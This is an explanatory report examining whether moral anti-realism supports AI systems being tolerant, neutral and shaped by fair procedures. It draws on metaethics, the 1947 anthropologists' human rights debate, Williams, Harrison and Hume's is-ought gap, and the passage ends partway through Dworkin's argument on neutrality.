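# Moral anti-realism as an argument for tolerance, neutrality and fair procedures in AI values

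## The argument and the terms it uses

Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral claim is true independently of what people think or feel about it. It is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true, and on its face it recommends no particular conduct. But many people have concluded from it that if nobody's morality is the correct one, nobody should force theirs on others. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a version of this thought, because their systems answer moral questions for people with very different moral outlooks. An outlook here is a person's or group's connected set of moral values and judgements. If no outlook is objectively correct, it can seem to follow that AI systems should tolerate them all, stay neutral between them and take their own values from a fair procedure. In this report, "the tolerance argument"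 refers to this reasoning.

Suppose a company offers one AI assistant to users in many countries, and a user asks it whether assisted dying (a doctor helping a gravely ill patient to die at the patient's request) is wrong. Some users think it is never permissible, and others think that refusing it is cruel. The company has to train the assistant to condemn the practice, defend it, set out both sides, go along with whatever the user seems to believe, or decline to answer. Each of these options, including declining, is a decision about values. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, makes the general point that designers of an AI system cannot avoid making normative choices where values fundamentally conflict.

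In steps, the tolerance argument runs as follows.

- P1: No moral outlook is privileged, since none is correct independently of what people value or agree to.
- P2: So none has a better claim than its rivals to a place in an AI system.
- P3: Building an outlook into an AI system imposes it on those users who reject it.
- P4: Imposing an outlook that has no better claim is wrong.
- C: So AI systems should tolerate rival outlooks, stay neutral between them and take their values from a fair procedure.

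Some people do reason in roughly this way. The forum post *reminder morality is unsolved* says that researchers in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to act on the goals and values people want them to have) tend to assume their own favourite metaethics and build on it. Its example is the inference that, because moral anti-realism is true, empowering humans in straightforward ways is fine. That conclusion is not C, but the inference makes a similar leap from what morality is to what to do with AI.

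### What anti-realists deny

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Dancy (2011) writes in *Moral realism* that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, just as they cannot make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is. For a realist of this kind, "Assisted dying is wrong" is true or false as a matter of fact, and a country that voted unanimously on it might still be mistaken.

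Some philosophers use "realism" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines a realist as someone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them succeed. It says that only some realist accounts add that these facts are independent of human thought. The tolerance argument needs the stricter sense, because P1 denies this independence.

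Anti-realists disagree about what someone is doing when they say "Assisted dying is wrong". Error theorists agree with realists that the speaker is attributing a property, moral wrongness, to a practice, but they think nothing has that property. John Mackie, who coined the term "error theory" in 1977, thought that moral talk commits us to objective demands on our conduct and that the world contains none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the view to atheism, according to which believers make real assertions about a God who does not exist. For an error theorist, "Assisted dying is wrong" is untrue, but so is "Assisted dying is morally permissible", so the theory does not support a campaigner for legalisation.

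Expressivists deny that the sentence reports anything. A. J. Ayer held that "Stealing money is wrong" works like "Stealing money!!" said in a special tone of disapproval. On this view, a person who calls assisted dying wrong is voicing an attitude towards it. Simon Blackburn's later "quasi-realism" starts from the same place but tries to justify saying that moral claims are true, and even that stealing would be wrong whatever we felt about it. If this succeeds, an expressivist can still insist in ordinary moral conversation that some outlooks are better than others, so P1 fits expressivism less well than it first appeared to.

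Relativists hold that moral claims are true or justified only relative to the standards of a society or person. On this view, "Assisted dying is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to its neighbour, and there is no further question of whether it is simply true. Relativism is usually classed as anti-realist, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that strictly it need not be. Someone could believe it is an objective fact about the universe that different castes have different duties. The usual version ties the standards to people's own traditions, convictions or practices, and this is the version that supports P1.

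Constructivists say that correct moral principles are those that a suitable procedure or standpoint would yield, such as the standpoint of fully rational agents or of an impartial spectator. On this view, assisted dying is wrong if the principles that such judges would endorse rule it out. Constructivists disagree about which standpoint is the right one, and philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is an alternative to realism or a kind of it. Either way, a constructivist can grant that no outlook is correct independently of what people would agree to, and still hold that the right procedure gives everyone the same answer, which would make one outlook privileged. The inference that P1 marks with "since" therefore holds for only some anti-realists.

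### Disagreement, uncertainty and conflicting values

Writers on AI often rely on claims that a moral realist could accept instead of P1. The most common is that people disagree. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on realism points out, disagreement occurs in virtually every field, including those where no one doubts that there are facts to find. Realists can also explain moral disagreement. Two people might share every moral principle and still differ over assisted dying because only one of them expects legalisation to put pressure on disabled patients. Or self-interest and strong feeling may have distorted somebody's judgement. Anti-realists reply that their own view better explains the depth of moral disagreement. Perhaps it does, but a writer who infers anti-realism from disagreement has to make that argument. Some writers on AI never make it and don't need to. *From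 Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), for example, grounds pluralism in the fact that reasonable people disagree in ways that an appeal to facts cannot resolve, partly because they disagree about which facts matter. A realist could accept both the disagreement and this explanation of it.

Moral uncertainty is also distinct from anti-realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of anti-realism includes nothing about what anyone knows or has reason to believe. A realist may have no idea whether assisted dying is wrong, and if moral facts do not depend on what we think, everybody might miss them. A person who regards morality as a human product can still be quite certain about its contents, much as a jeweller can know that a diamond is worth $1,000 although the price depends entirely on people. A developer who says "we don't know whose morality is right" is expressing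 uncertainty, which leaves open the possibility that somebody's morality is right.

The third claim, value pluralism, is that there are many genuine values, which conflict and which no single scale can rank. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, thought that liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, were objective values of this sort, and he rejected the label "relativist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) states that value pluralism is independent of any metaethical view and does not imply that all value systems are equally true. These conflicts can arise within one person's outlook, so value pluralism is not a claim about how people differ. When a patient asks to die, for example, a doctor can feel the pull of both mercy and protecting life.

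Research papers move easily between these ideas. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), which presents a method for steering the values that language models express, defines value pluralism as the view that there are multiple irreducible moral values, then says that pluralism motivates designs which capture legitimate diversity instead of a single "average". But a group can be diverse without containing any value pluralists, if each member recognises exactly one value and no two recognise the same one, and a group of like-minded value pluralists has no diversity to capture. There may be good arguments for pluralistic AI that begin from disagreement, from uncertainty or from plural values, but they are different from the argument that begins at P1, and refuting that argument would not refute them.

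### Where the argument may break

The step from P1 to P2 depends on what "better claim" means. In a first, non-moral sense, an outlook has a better claim if it is correct and its rivals are not, as an accurate map has a better claim than a faulty one to a place in a navigation system. P2 then follows almost directly from P1, because if P1 is true, no outlook has this credential. Outlooks still differ in other credentials, such as how many users hold them, how coherent they are and how closely they match the law.

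In the moral sense of the words, an outlook has a better claim if developers ought to prefer it. On this reading, P2 is a first-order moral claim, a claim about what is right, wrong, good or bad, and it does not follow from P1. An anti-realist can consistently accept P1 and think that slavery is monstrous and that an outlook permitting it deserves no place in any AI system, while holding that this judgement rests entirely on human attitudes.

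P4 sounds right mainly in the moral sense. If developers have no good reason to prefer one outlook, then forcing it on people who reject it does look arbitrary. In the non-moral sense, P4 condemns imposing any outlook that lacks independent truth, which, given P1, means every outlook, including the anti-slavery one. A reader who accepts P2 in one sense and P4 in the other will find the argument persuasive even though its conclusion does not follow.

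P4 is the other weak point, for the simpler reason that it is itself a moral claim. It serves as a bridge premise, a moral premise added to a metaethical one so that a conclusion about conduct follows. Without something like it, the "should" in C would not follow, because, as Hume argued, an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" alone. But P1 applies to P4 as much as to any other moral claim, so someone who accepts P1 cannot present P4 as an objective truth that intolerant people have overlooked. They can still hold it as a value of their own. Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on AI and the control of the future, writes in this spirit about the parts of "our own values" that concern pluralism and tolerance. This position is coherent, but it gives someone who does not share those values no reason to accept C.

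P4 doesn't need anti-realism either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several good reasons for toleration, including respect for autonomy, a commitment to pacifism, kindness, the hope of reciprocity and modesty about one's ability to judge others. Realists can appeal to all of them. If such reasons are enough to support P4, P1 may add little to the argument.

P3 deserves more attention than it has had, and it has some support. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, observes that engineers still decide which ethical framework and values their products follow, and *Positive Alignment* warns that large AI systems cannot assume a single moral doctrine without reproducing cultural hegemony at scale. But an assistant that tells a user that assisted dying is wrong has so far only stated a view. Cohen, in *Defining Toleration*, describes a man who tries to talk his sister out of an abortion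 but doesn't stop her when she leaves for the clinic, and he does not count this attempt at rational persuasion as interference. If that is right, P3 holds more clearly for an assistant that withholds information or help than for one that merely states a view. A defender of P3 could answer that an assistant that gives the same opinion to millions of people is unlike one brother talking to his sister. Perhaps so, but then the imposition comes from the scale, and the premise should mention it.

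### Three demands in one conclusion

C asks for tolerance, for neutrality and for a fair procedure, and an AI system could satisfy any one of these without the others.

Tolerance means not interfering with conduct or views that one disapproves of and could try to stop. On Cohen's account, a passer-by with no interest in baseball does not tolerate the game in the park, because tolerance requires disapproval, and a parent who lets a child smoke because stopping it is too much bother is permissive rather than tolerant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* adds that toleration involves objections to a practice, stronger reasons for accepting it anyway, and a limit past which the reasons for rejecting it outweigh those for accepting it. The entry calls toleration a "normatively dependent" concept because it cannot supply any of these reasons itself.

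An assistant with no disposition to judge anything therefore has nothing to tolerate. Tolerance can apply only if the assistant or the company behind it already has an outlook, and C seemed to be advice against having one. An assistant that told a user assisted dying was wrong, and then accurately explained how to apply for it where it was legal, would be tolerant but not neutral.

Neutrality in the relevant sense, liberal neutrality, is the principle that an authority should not favour one conception of the good life over others. Its defenders regard it as the natural extension of religious tolerance, according to *Liberal neutrality on the good*, and the family resemblance is real. Cohen suggests that a liberal state's neutrality can be understood as a policy of equal toleration. But Cohen also notes that one can be neutral between two parties by tolerating neither, "perhaps even by killing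 both". An assistant that blocked every conversation about assisted dying would treat opponents and supporters exactly alike and would obstruct them both. (There are several kinds of neutrality, and an AI system may manage one while failing another.)

The demand for a fair procedure applies at a different stage, when somebody decides how the assistant will behave. In *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility*, Engelmann and Movva (2025) distinguish two strategies that researchers had grouped together. Procedural pluralism gives people with different outlooks a share in deciding how an AI system behaves. Behavioural pluralism has the system express or adapt to several outlooks in its answers, using the approaches that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls Overton, steerable or distributional.

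A pluralist procedure can produce answers that aren't pluralist, and the reverse is also possible. If the company let a representative assembly of its users settle the assisted dying question, and the assembly voted after a fair debate that the assistant should call the practice wrong, the procedure would be pluralist but the answers would not. If three executives instead decided that the assistant should always present four perspectives, the answers would be pluralist but users would have had no say in them. This confusion is common in pluralistic alignment, the research field concerned with building AI systems that serve people with differing values. A recent survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), found that existing work often mixes up what pluralistic behaviour a model should show, whose preferences set the standard and what evidence would demonstrate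 success.

One can also accept the observation that moves many people towards C but reject much of C. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree with the pluralists that there is no single "humanity" for AI to align with, but consider pluralism dangerous as the main directive. They want every system trained to a non-negotiable floor of competence, bounded by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for pluralism in language, conventions and the wide range of value trade-offs that respect the floor. This proposal allows a good deal of tolerance, but it gives up neutrality towards any outlook that violates the floor. If the floor really is non-negotiable, even a fair procedure could not remove it.

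## The anthropologists' case for tolerance and its critics

The best-known version of the step from P1 to C is the anthropologists' argument from the variety of human moralities to a duty of tolerance. Their colleagues asked where that tolerance would stop. The argument began as a reaction against the colonial assumption, held by most Europeans and shared by the early anthropologists, that European moral values were superior to everyone else's. Franz Boas and his students in the United States challenged this assumption in the first half of the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), the thought that relativism implies tolerance is still popular, but most philosophers believe it is mistaken.

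### Westermarck's prediction and Benedict's conclusion

Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and anthropologist, made the most cautious version of the case for tolerance. He held that moral judgements rest on emotions, and that an emotion, unlike the belief behind it, cannot be true or false. Someone who takes a shape in the dark for a ghost has a false belief, but the fear itself isn't false. Critics said that this doctrine would corrupt people. Westermarck answered in *Ethical Relativity* (1932) that if people saw that morality has no absolute standard, they would perhaps be both more tolerant and more critical in their judgements. They would be more critical because tracing the history of moral notions shows that many originated in ignorance, superstition or sentimental dislike.

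Stroup (1980), in *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism*, points out that this is a prediction about what people would do, not a rule that they ought to be tolerant. Relativism removes one support for intolerance, the belief that one's own morality is the only real one, but people can still be intolerant when they regard their moral views as mere feelings. Westermarck also did not want unlimited tolerance. He thought morality would suffer "a serious loss" if we had to recognise as right whatever anybody holds to be right, and he went on judging other people's conduct by his own feelings rather than theirs. He kept using the ordinary moral words to do so, much as people who know some astronomy still talk about the sunrise.

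Ruth Benedict, one of Boas's students, went further in *Patterns of Culture* (1934), arguing that conduct one society admires can look insane in another. The Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest held contests of rivalry that the Zuñi of New Mexico would have considered mad, and a Kwakiutl nobleman as indifferent to dominance as the Zuñi would have seemed a simpleton. She ended the book by looking forward to a social faith that would accept humanity's "co-existing and equally valid patterns of life" as a new basis for tolerance.

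"Equally valid" is a far stronger phrase than anything in Westermarck's prediction, but much of Benedict's case for tolerance doesn't depend on it. She wanted Americans to tolerate unusual individuals because she believed that the fear of being different was helping to fill the country's mental hospitals, and because nobody could show that greater permissiveness harmed a society. A moral realist could accept all of this argument, since it rests on human suffering. Benedict was also willing to judge. She considered the ministers of Puritan New England neurotic, rather than the women they put to death as witches, and she thought customs that caused too much suffering and frustration should change.

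### The Statement on Human Rights

In 1947 a United Nations commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt was preparing what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) asked the commission how such a declaration could apply to all human beings and not merely express the values of Western Europe and America. Melville Herskovits, another of Boas's students, wrote the statement. The Association now says he wrote it in a personal capacity, but Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, reports finding a letter in which Herskovits sent the Association's president a draft revised so that it could go to the commission "from the Association".

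Herskovits offered the commission three propositions:

- Individuals realise their personalities through their culture, so respect for individual differences entails respect for cultural differences.
- Respect for differences between cultures is "validated by the scientific fact" that nobody has discovered a technique for evaluating cultures qualitatively.
- Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's moral code is to that extent less applicable to humanity as a whole.

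Herskovits asked the commission to include a statement of people's right to live according to their own traditions. He thought it could define what human groups owe one another only after it had done this. His request was a response to colonial rule, under which Europeans and Americans had used doctrines such as the "white man's burden" to justify exploiting millions of people and denying them control of their own affairs. He also reminded the commission that slave-owners had helped write the American Declaration of Independence.

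Pomona College's teaching handout *Anthropologists and moral relativism* lists three arguments for tolerance. The first is that leaving other cultures alone is the best way to realise universal values, such as individual freedom. The second is political, that Europeans have behaved so badly that it makes sense to put as many barriers as possible in their way. The third, the relativist argument, is that each culture has different moral standards and should therefore define its own members' rights. Only the third starts from anything like P1, and it is probably the weakest. The colonial record is good evidence that powerful people who feel sure of their moral superiority do terrible harm, and one can learn caution from it without believing that no culture's values are better than another's.

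Herskovits wanted the "scientific fact" that no technique exists for ranking cultures to justify respect for foreign customs. If this is true, science doesn't support contempt for those customs, but it doesn't support respect for them either. His proposition about individuals helps by adding a moral premise, that individuals deserve respect, but this is the kind of universal principle that his claim about the relativity of values puts in doubt. The premise can also justify criticizing a culture, when a society prevents its own members from developing.

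### Steward's dilemma and the Association's change of mind

*American Anthropologist*, the journal that had published the Statement, printed two responses in 1948. Julian Steward, of Columbia University, did not object to a plea for understanding and tolerance towards peoples subjected to "civilizing influences", but he argued that a universal principle must also apply to powerful nations. Herskovits had written that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". Steward doubted that anthropologists meant to approve of the caste system in India, its racial counterpart in the United States, or economic imperialism.

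Another example was Germany, where young people had in a sense realised their personalities through the Nazi youth movement. Herskovits had allowed that "underlying cultural values" may be called on to restrain a political system that denies citizens a part in government or sets out to conquer weaker peoples. Steward suspected that this was a loophole for excluding Germany, and said it looked like "the fatal breach in the dyke". He argued that either we tolerate everything and do not interfere, or we fight intolerance and conquest in all their forms, and then somebody has to decide where to draw the line. He was also surprised that anthropologists, who had always stressed how closely a culture's values are connected, proposed to use some of those values against the rest. He concluded that the Statement was a value judgement however one read it, even though it denied that science offers a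 basis for making any.

H. G. Barnett's *On Science and Human Rights* followed Steward's comment in the same issue. Pomona College's reading list *Relativism* includes both pieces to show how controversial the Statement was among anthropologists.

The Statement perhaps did not require tolerance of Nazi Germany's wars. If every people has a right to live by its own traditions, the invasion of Poland violated the Poles' right, and Herskovits could condemn it without ranking German culture below Polish culture. But he would have to treat that right as binding on Germans whatever their own values, which fits badly with his relativism. A government's treatment of its own citizens was harder for him to condemn. He could appeal only to values the society already held, and it is a matter of luck whether a society has values that condemn the abuse. German Jews might have claimed protection as a group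 with their own traditions, but the Statement doesn't settle which groups count.

Anthropologists gradually moved away from cultural relativism. Brown (2008) recounts in *Cultural Relativism 2.0* that Ralph Linton was already arguing in the 1940s for ethical universals at a high level of abstraction, and that Clyde Kluckhohn rejected both extreme relativism and extreme absolutism in 1955. Governments that violated human rights later used relativist reasoning to defend themselves, which hurt the doctrine's standing. Brown gives great weight to feminist scholarship, which stopped treating societies as moral wholes and described men and women struggling over conflicting interests. An outsider who wants to respect a society's values therefore has to ask which of its members hold them.

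Some anthropologists kept relativism but stopped inferring tolerance from it. Alison Dundes Renteln argued in a 1988 article that the central insight of relativism is enculturation, the process by which people absorb their society's standards. Understood this way, relativism permits moral criticism and is compatible with values that all cultures share. In *Anthropologists, Cultural Relativism, and Universal Rights*, Fluehr-Lobban (1995) urged colleagues to do more to protect the rights of the people they study.

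Four years later the members adopted the American Anthropological Association's *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999). They accepted "an ethical responsibility to protest and oppose" any culture or society that denies people the opportunity to realise their humanity, and used the Universal Declaration as their baseline. They held that people and groups have a right to produce and change their own ways of life, as long as they do not diminish the same capacity in others. Steward had asked for this sort of line. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) describes the 1999 position as "radically different" from that of 1947, and confirms and expands the 1999 commitment.

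Herskovits had argued that the lack of a scientific technique for evaluating cultures validated respect for them. In 1999 the Association declared that its knowledge of the universal human capacity for culture "entails an ethical commitment" to everyone's equal opportunity to realise that capacity. Despite the change, both arguments move from a finding about human beings to an obligation without stating a moral premise. The 1999 obligation is attractive, but the anthropology gives no reason to accept it to someone who doesn't already care about equal opportunity.

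### Stace, Williams and the word "right"

Philosophers had discussed this question a decade before Steward. Ressler's (2008) review of the dispute, *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited*, quotes W. T. Stace's 1937 reply to Westermarck. Stace agreed that people who believe any moral standard is as good as any other will probably be more tolerant, but he objected that they will tolerate widow-burning, human sacrifice, slavery and torture, which "is not the kind of toleration that we want." Philosophers have since named this type of argument the *argumentum ad Nazium*, although Stace was writing before the Holocaust.

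William Swabey replied in 1942 that Westermarck wanted us to sift our moral judgements critically and keep only those that express our real approval or disapproval, not to tolerate everything indiscriminately. This is a fair reading, since Westermarck predicted more critical judgement and more tolerance in the same sentence. But it weakens the case for tolerance, because people who sincerely detest their neighbours' religion could sift their judgements carefully and remain just as intolerant.

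Stace's objection has more force against Benedict's "equally valid patterns of life", but even there it works only if relativism leads to tolerance. If relativism doesn't lead to tolerance, relativists can condemn slavery, but they lose their argument for tolerance.

Bernard Williams attacked the inference from relativism to tolerance in *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 introduction to ethics. His target was a view he called vulgar relativism. Its adherents hold that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", which they explain by the function a practice serves there. They conclude that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. But this conclusion is about how members of every society should treat other societies, so it uses "wrong" in a non-relative sense, which their definition rules out.

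Williams's example was human sacrifice among the Ashanti, a people of present-day Ghana. The relativist starts by saying that sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti, in the sense of being useful to their society. People take this to mean that it was right among the Ashanti, and then that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, so outsiders had no business interfering. But under the relativist's definition, it follows only that non-interference was useful to the outsiders' own society. That isn't what the relativist wanted to say, and Williams doubted that it was even true.

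Williams also argued more generally that if societies disagree about morality, they can also disagree about how to treat people with a different morality. The existence of that disagreement therefore cannot by itself place a principle of tolerance above it. He recalled the horror of Cortés's soldiers when they came upon the Aztec temples of sacrifice, and thought it absurd to dismiss their reaction as parochial. He granted that the Spaniards may have had no right to be in Mexico, but replied that this is a non-relative moral judgement too, and that a burglar who finds the householder trying to murder somebody is not obliged to stand by because he is trespassing. Williams was not defending colonialism, and he accepted that people have often interfered when they should not have, and with more brutality than they were trying to stop.

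Stroup considers vulgar relativism a caricature, and complains that Williams identified nobody who held it. He also denies that it is inconsistent. If "right" means "accepted as the preferred practice within a given society", then "It is wrong to interfere with other societies" is true in any society that prefers tolerance. Such societies are possible, so a member of one could assert all of vulgar relativism without contradiction. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves tolerance as a local custom, since the same definition makes conquest right in a society that prefers conquest.

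Thomas Bennigson, whose 1999 defence Ressler summarises, also thinks that the relativist can use "right" in a relative sense throughout, and he tries to derive more from it. His argument distinguishes two kinds of relativism. For an appraiser relativist, the standards that matter are those of the person judging, so a British official can call Ashanti sacrifice wrong, and the theory gives him no reason not to intervene. For an agent relativist, the standards that matter are those of the people being judged. If the Ashanti's standards permit sacrifice, an official who prevents it is stopping something permissible. Bennigson arrives at tolerance by adding principles about when it is acceptable to interfere with others, which he thinks people plausibly already hold.

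Ressler suspects that the added principles support tolerance without any help from relativism. If they would justify tolerance whenever people merely disagree, relativism adds nothing to the argument. Bennigson himself recognised this problem in the work of David Wong, who adds a principle of respect for rational autonomy. Agent relativism faces another difficulty because the official is also an agent. If British standards require officials to suppress human sacrifice, then by this theory the interference is right. Bennigson's principles could forbid it only if they bound the official regardless of British standards, and then Williams's objection would apply again.

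### The doctor and the blood transfusion

Geoffrey Harrison's 1976 article on relativism and tolerance, which Ressler considers the clearest analysis of the question, centers on a doctor who must decide whether to give a child a blood transfusion that the parents reject on religious grounds. Harrison denied that the doctor can settle who is entitled to decide without also settling what to do. Deferring to the parents is itself a decision, and it leaves the child without the transfusion.

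Harrison then distinguished observers of moral systems from participants in them. Relativism is an observer's theory about moralities in general, while anyone who recommends tolerance is participating in a particular morality. A relativist can do both, but the theory doesn't support the recommendation because, on Harrison's view, no moral conclusion follows from a description alone.

According to Ressler, Harrison thought that tolerance seems to follow from relativism because relativists say one moral system is "as good as" another, and the phrase has two readings. On the non-moral reading, the systems are equal in formal respects, so they may be equally consistent, for example, or equally impossible to deduce from the facts. This doesn't imply a duty to tolerate anyone. On the moral reading, "as good as" is a moral judgment, so anyone who makes it becomes a participant. But adopting a morality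 means rejecting whatever in its rivals is incompatible with it, so a participant can't keep treating them all as equally good. "Better claim" in P2 has the same two readings. John Tilley later found a similar ambiguity in the relativist's assertion that we cannot "impose" our morality on others, and P3 and P4 both rely on the word "impose".

### Tolerance, contempt or competition

Harrison assumed, dogmatically by his own admission, that facts and values are strictly separate. Ressler asks what happens without that assumption. Suppose that people who recognise the equal standing of rival moralities must respond in a way that reflects this equality. Tolerance would meet the requirement, since a tolerant person can regard all the moralities as equally good. But a person could also meet it by holding them all in contempt, their own included, as equally bad. Or they could compete, as athletes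 do when they recognise their opponents as worthy rivals, and even as friends, and still try their hardest to beat them.

Competition is the most awkward of these responses for the tolerance argument because it is so ordinary. Missionaries and party activists compete all the time. The fairness of sport doesn't help the argument, because the rules that require it come from the sport rather than from the equality of the teams. Rivals of equal standing who share no rules may fight however they like.

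Tolerance does not imply moral relativism either. In the seventeenth century Jonas Proast warned John Locke that religious toleration would lead to moral relativism. Ressler replies that tolerant people who know which view is correct can tolerate the others as mistakes, while those who don't know are in no position to claim that several views are equally valid.

Benito Mussolini is the standard example of an intolerant relativist, and Ressler notes that both Tilley and Gordon Graham cite him as one. In 1921, the year before he came to power, Mussolini claimed that fascism was relativist. He reasoned that since all ideologies are fictions of equal value, everyone has the right to create their own and to try to enforce it with all the energy they have.

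Mussolini makes the same mistake that Williams found in vulgar relativism but draws the opposite conclusion. A right to enforce one's ideology and a right to be left alone are both non-relative, and neither follows from the equal value of ideologies. So Mussolini did not show that relativism supports fascism. Without the word "right", however, his position is coherent. It is that no ideology is privileged, that he prefers his own, and that he will fight for it. Someone who holds this position accepts P1, and P2 in the non-moral sense, but rejects P4.

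The coherence of this position refutes the claim that accepting P1 commits a person to tolerance. A relativist who was intolerant because of confused reasoning would not be a counterexample, just as a student's wrong answer doesn't refute a theorem.

Relativism could still be true, whatever a dictator does with it. The tolerance argument also stands, provided its defenders present P4 openly as a moral premise and argue for it. Westermarck said "perhaps" and was speaking of people in general, so one intolerant relativist is little evidence against his prediction, just as one long-lived smoker is little evidence against the claim that smoking shortens lives. Testing the prediction requires comparing many people who believe in an absolute moral standard with many who don't, as psychologists have since done.

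## Whether a theory of what morality is can tell us what to do

Geoffrey Harrison assumed that no moral conclusion follows from a description alone. If he was right, P1 can't establish C on its own, because P1 describes what morality is and C is about what developers should do. Scorzo (2011), in *The Meta-Ethics of Normative Ethics*, notes that people outside philosophy often take this step in debates over gay equality, privacy, religious toleration and abortion, defending a liberty by saying that moral questions have no "objectively" right answers. Most metaethicists think this reasoning is mistaken. Scorzo agrees that it is often confused, but thinks metaethicists underplay something ordinary people have noticed, that nobody can completely separate how they moralise from how they theorise about morality.

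### Hume's gap and Prior's tea-drinkers

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained about moralists who begin with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is", and then switch without notice to statements joined by "ought". Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he wanted them to explain how they could deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind.

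Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, reads the law as the logical point that a valid argument's conclusion can't contain anything that wasn't already in its premises. On this reading, Hume did not rule out definitions that connect facts with values. He offered one himself, defining virtue as whatever mental quality gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval.

The New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior defended Hume's principle that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" when he was young, but in 1960 he published several counterexamples to it. The best known starts from the fact that the English commonly drink tea. Because "A" always entails "A or B", it follows that either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If this either-or sentence is a moral claim, Prior has derived a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we can imagine that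 the English have given up tea. That fact and the either-or sentence together entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so a moral claim again follows from premises that aren't moral claims.

Pigden's repair relies on the fact that the first argument would be valid with any ending. We could just as validly conclude that either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, or replace the ending with the claim that all New Zealanders ought *not* to be shot. Pigden calls an "ought" that can be replaced in this way "vacuous". In the second argument, changing the ending of the either-or premise would change what follows, so the "ought" is not vacuous and the premise counts as moral. Pigden's revised principle is that no "ought" can appear non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless "ought" appears in the premises. The proof requires treating "ought"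 as an ordinary word, not as logical vocabulary like "not" or "or". Gerhard Schurz does treat it as logical vocabulary, and proved a similar result in which the replaceable part is whatever the "ought" applies to.

Russell (2023), in *Barriers to Entailment*, argues that the case for Hume's principle is as strong as the case for several others, such as the principle that premises about the past never entail conclusions about the future. Her method, as Pigden's (2025) review explains it, represents what ought to happen by a set of ideal possible worlds, a device from logic. Changing which worlds count as ideal does not affect whether the English drink tea, but it can turn "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" from true to false. Russell proves that premises that such a change cannot affect never entail a conclusion that it can affect, unless the premises guarantee that the conclusion stays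 true whichever worlds count as ideal. Prior's first argument falls under this exception.

In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, Vranas (2010) objects to an earlier version of Russell's approach on the grounds that "A is necessary" describes a fact and yet entails "A is obligatory". Even if he is right, this doesn't help the tolerance argument, because developers can either impose an outlook or refrain, so neither is necessary.

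Pigden's principle gives us a simple way to test the step from P1 to P4. P1 doesn't contain the word "wrong", so if it logically entailed that imposing an outlook with no better claim is wrong, it would also entail that imposing one is admirable, and Mussolini would have as good a proof as Benedict.

The full tolerance argument, however, doesn't break Hume's rule, because P4 is its bridge premise. The objection does succeed against the short version common in conversation, that no morality is correct and *therefore* we mustn't impose ours. Anyone who argues this way has either left P4 unstated or made a logical mistake.

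Hume's principle doesn't support P1 either, although people have used it to argue that moral claims state no facts. Pigden answers that conclusions about hedgehogs don't follow by logic alone from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about hedgehogs.

### Blackburn and Dworkin on neutrality

Hume's principle is only about deduction, so P1 might still support P4 in some looser way, but many philosophers deny this too. *Metaethics and the Autonomy of Morality* (McPherson 2008) uses "neutrality" for the thesis that no metaethical theory is even relevant to justifying a theory of right and wrong. John Mackie, quoted in Bloomfield's *Archimedeanism and Why Metaethics Matters*, called views about the status of morality and views within it "not merely distinct but completely independent".

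Simon Blackburn agrees, at least about his own theory, expressivism. He insists that it requires nobody to revise their moral convictions, and that expressivists are not in favour of genocide (Blackburn 1996). He also says that "it takes a value to make a value", and that it takes one to undermine a value too. According to McPherson, Dreier (2002), in *Meta‐Ethics and Normative Commitment*, set out a metaethical theory that was meant to have no moral implications. If P1 has no moral implications, it does not support C, and any force the tolerance argument has comes from P4.

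Some metaethical theories do imply what we should do, so neutrality is false as a claim about all of them. McPherson's counterexample is a theory that G. E. Moore attributed to Jeremy Bentham, on which "right" means "conducive to general happiness". This is a theory about the meaning of a word, and it implies utilitarianism. A theory on which "wrong" meant "interfering with other people's choices" would imply tolerance just as directly, but only because tolerance was built into the definition. P1 only denies that any outlook is correct independently of people, so it contains no such definition.

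Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, argued that even someone who only denies that there is moral truth takes a side in moral disputes. Orsi (2020) summarises the position Dworkin attacked in three claims: there is no objective ethical truth, the grounds for denying it are not ethical, and this denial leaves moral controversies untouched. In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) called this position "archimedean", after the Greek mathematician who wanted a place to stand from which to move the earth.

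Dworkin imagined an argument about abortion after a diagnosis of serious fetal abnormality. One person says that abortion is forbidden, another that it is mandatory, and a third that it is permissible but not mandatory. The third person takes a side too, because their view implies that the other two are mistaken and that it would be wrong to interfere with the decision on moral grounds. A fourth person says that all three are wrong because moral judgements cannot be true or false. Dworkin held that this person also takes a side. If the fourth person is right, people who insist on an abortion for moral reasons are making a mistake, and so are people who object to one for moral reasons. This has the same practical consequence as saying that abortion is permissible.

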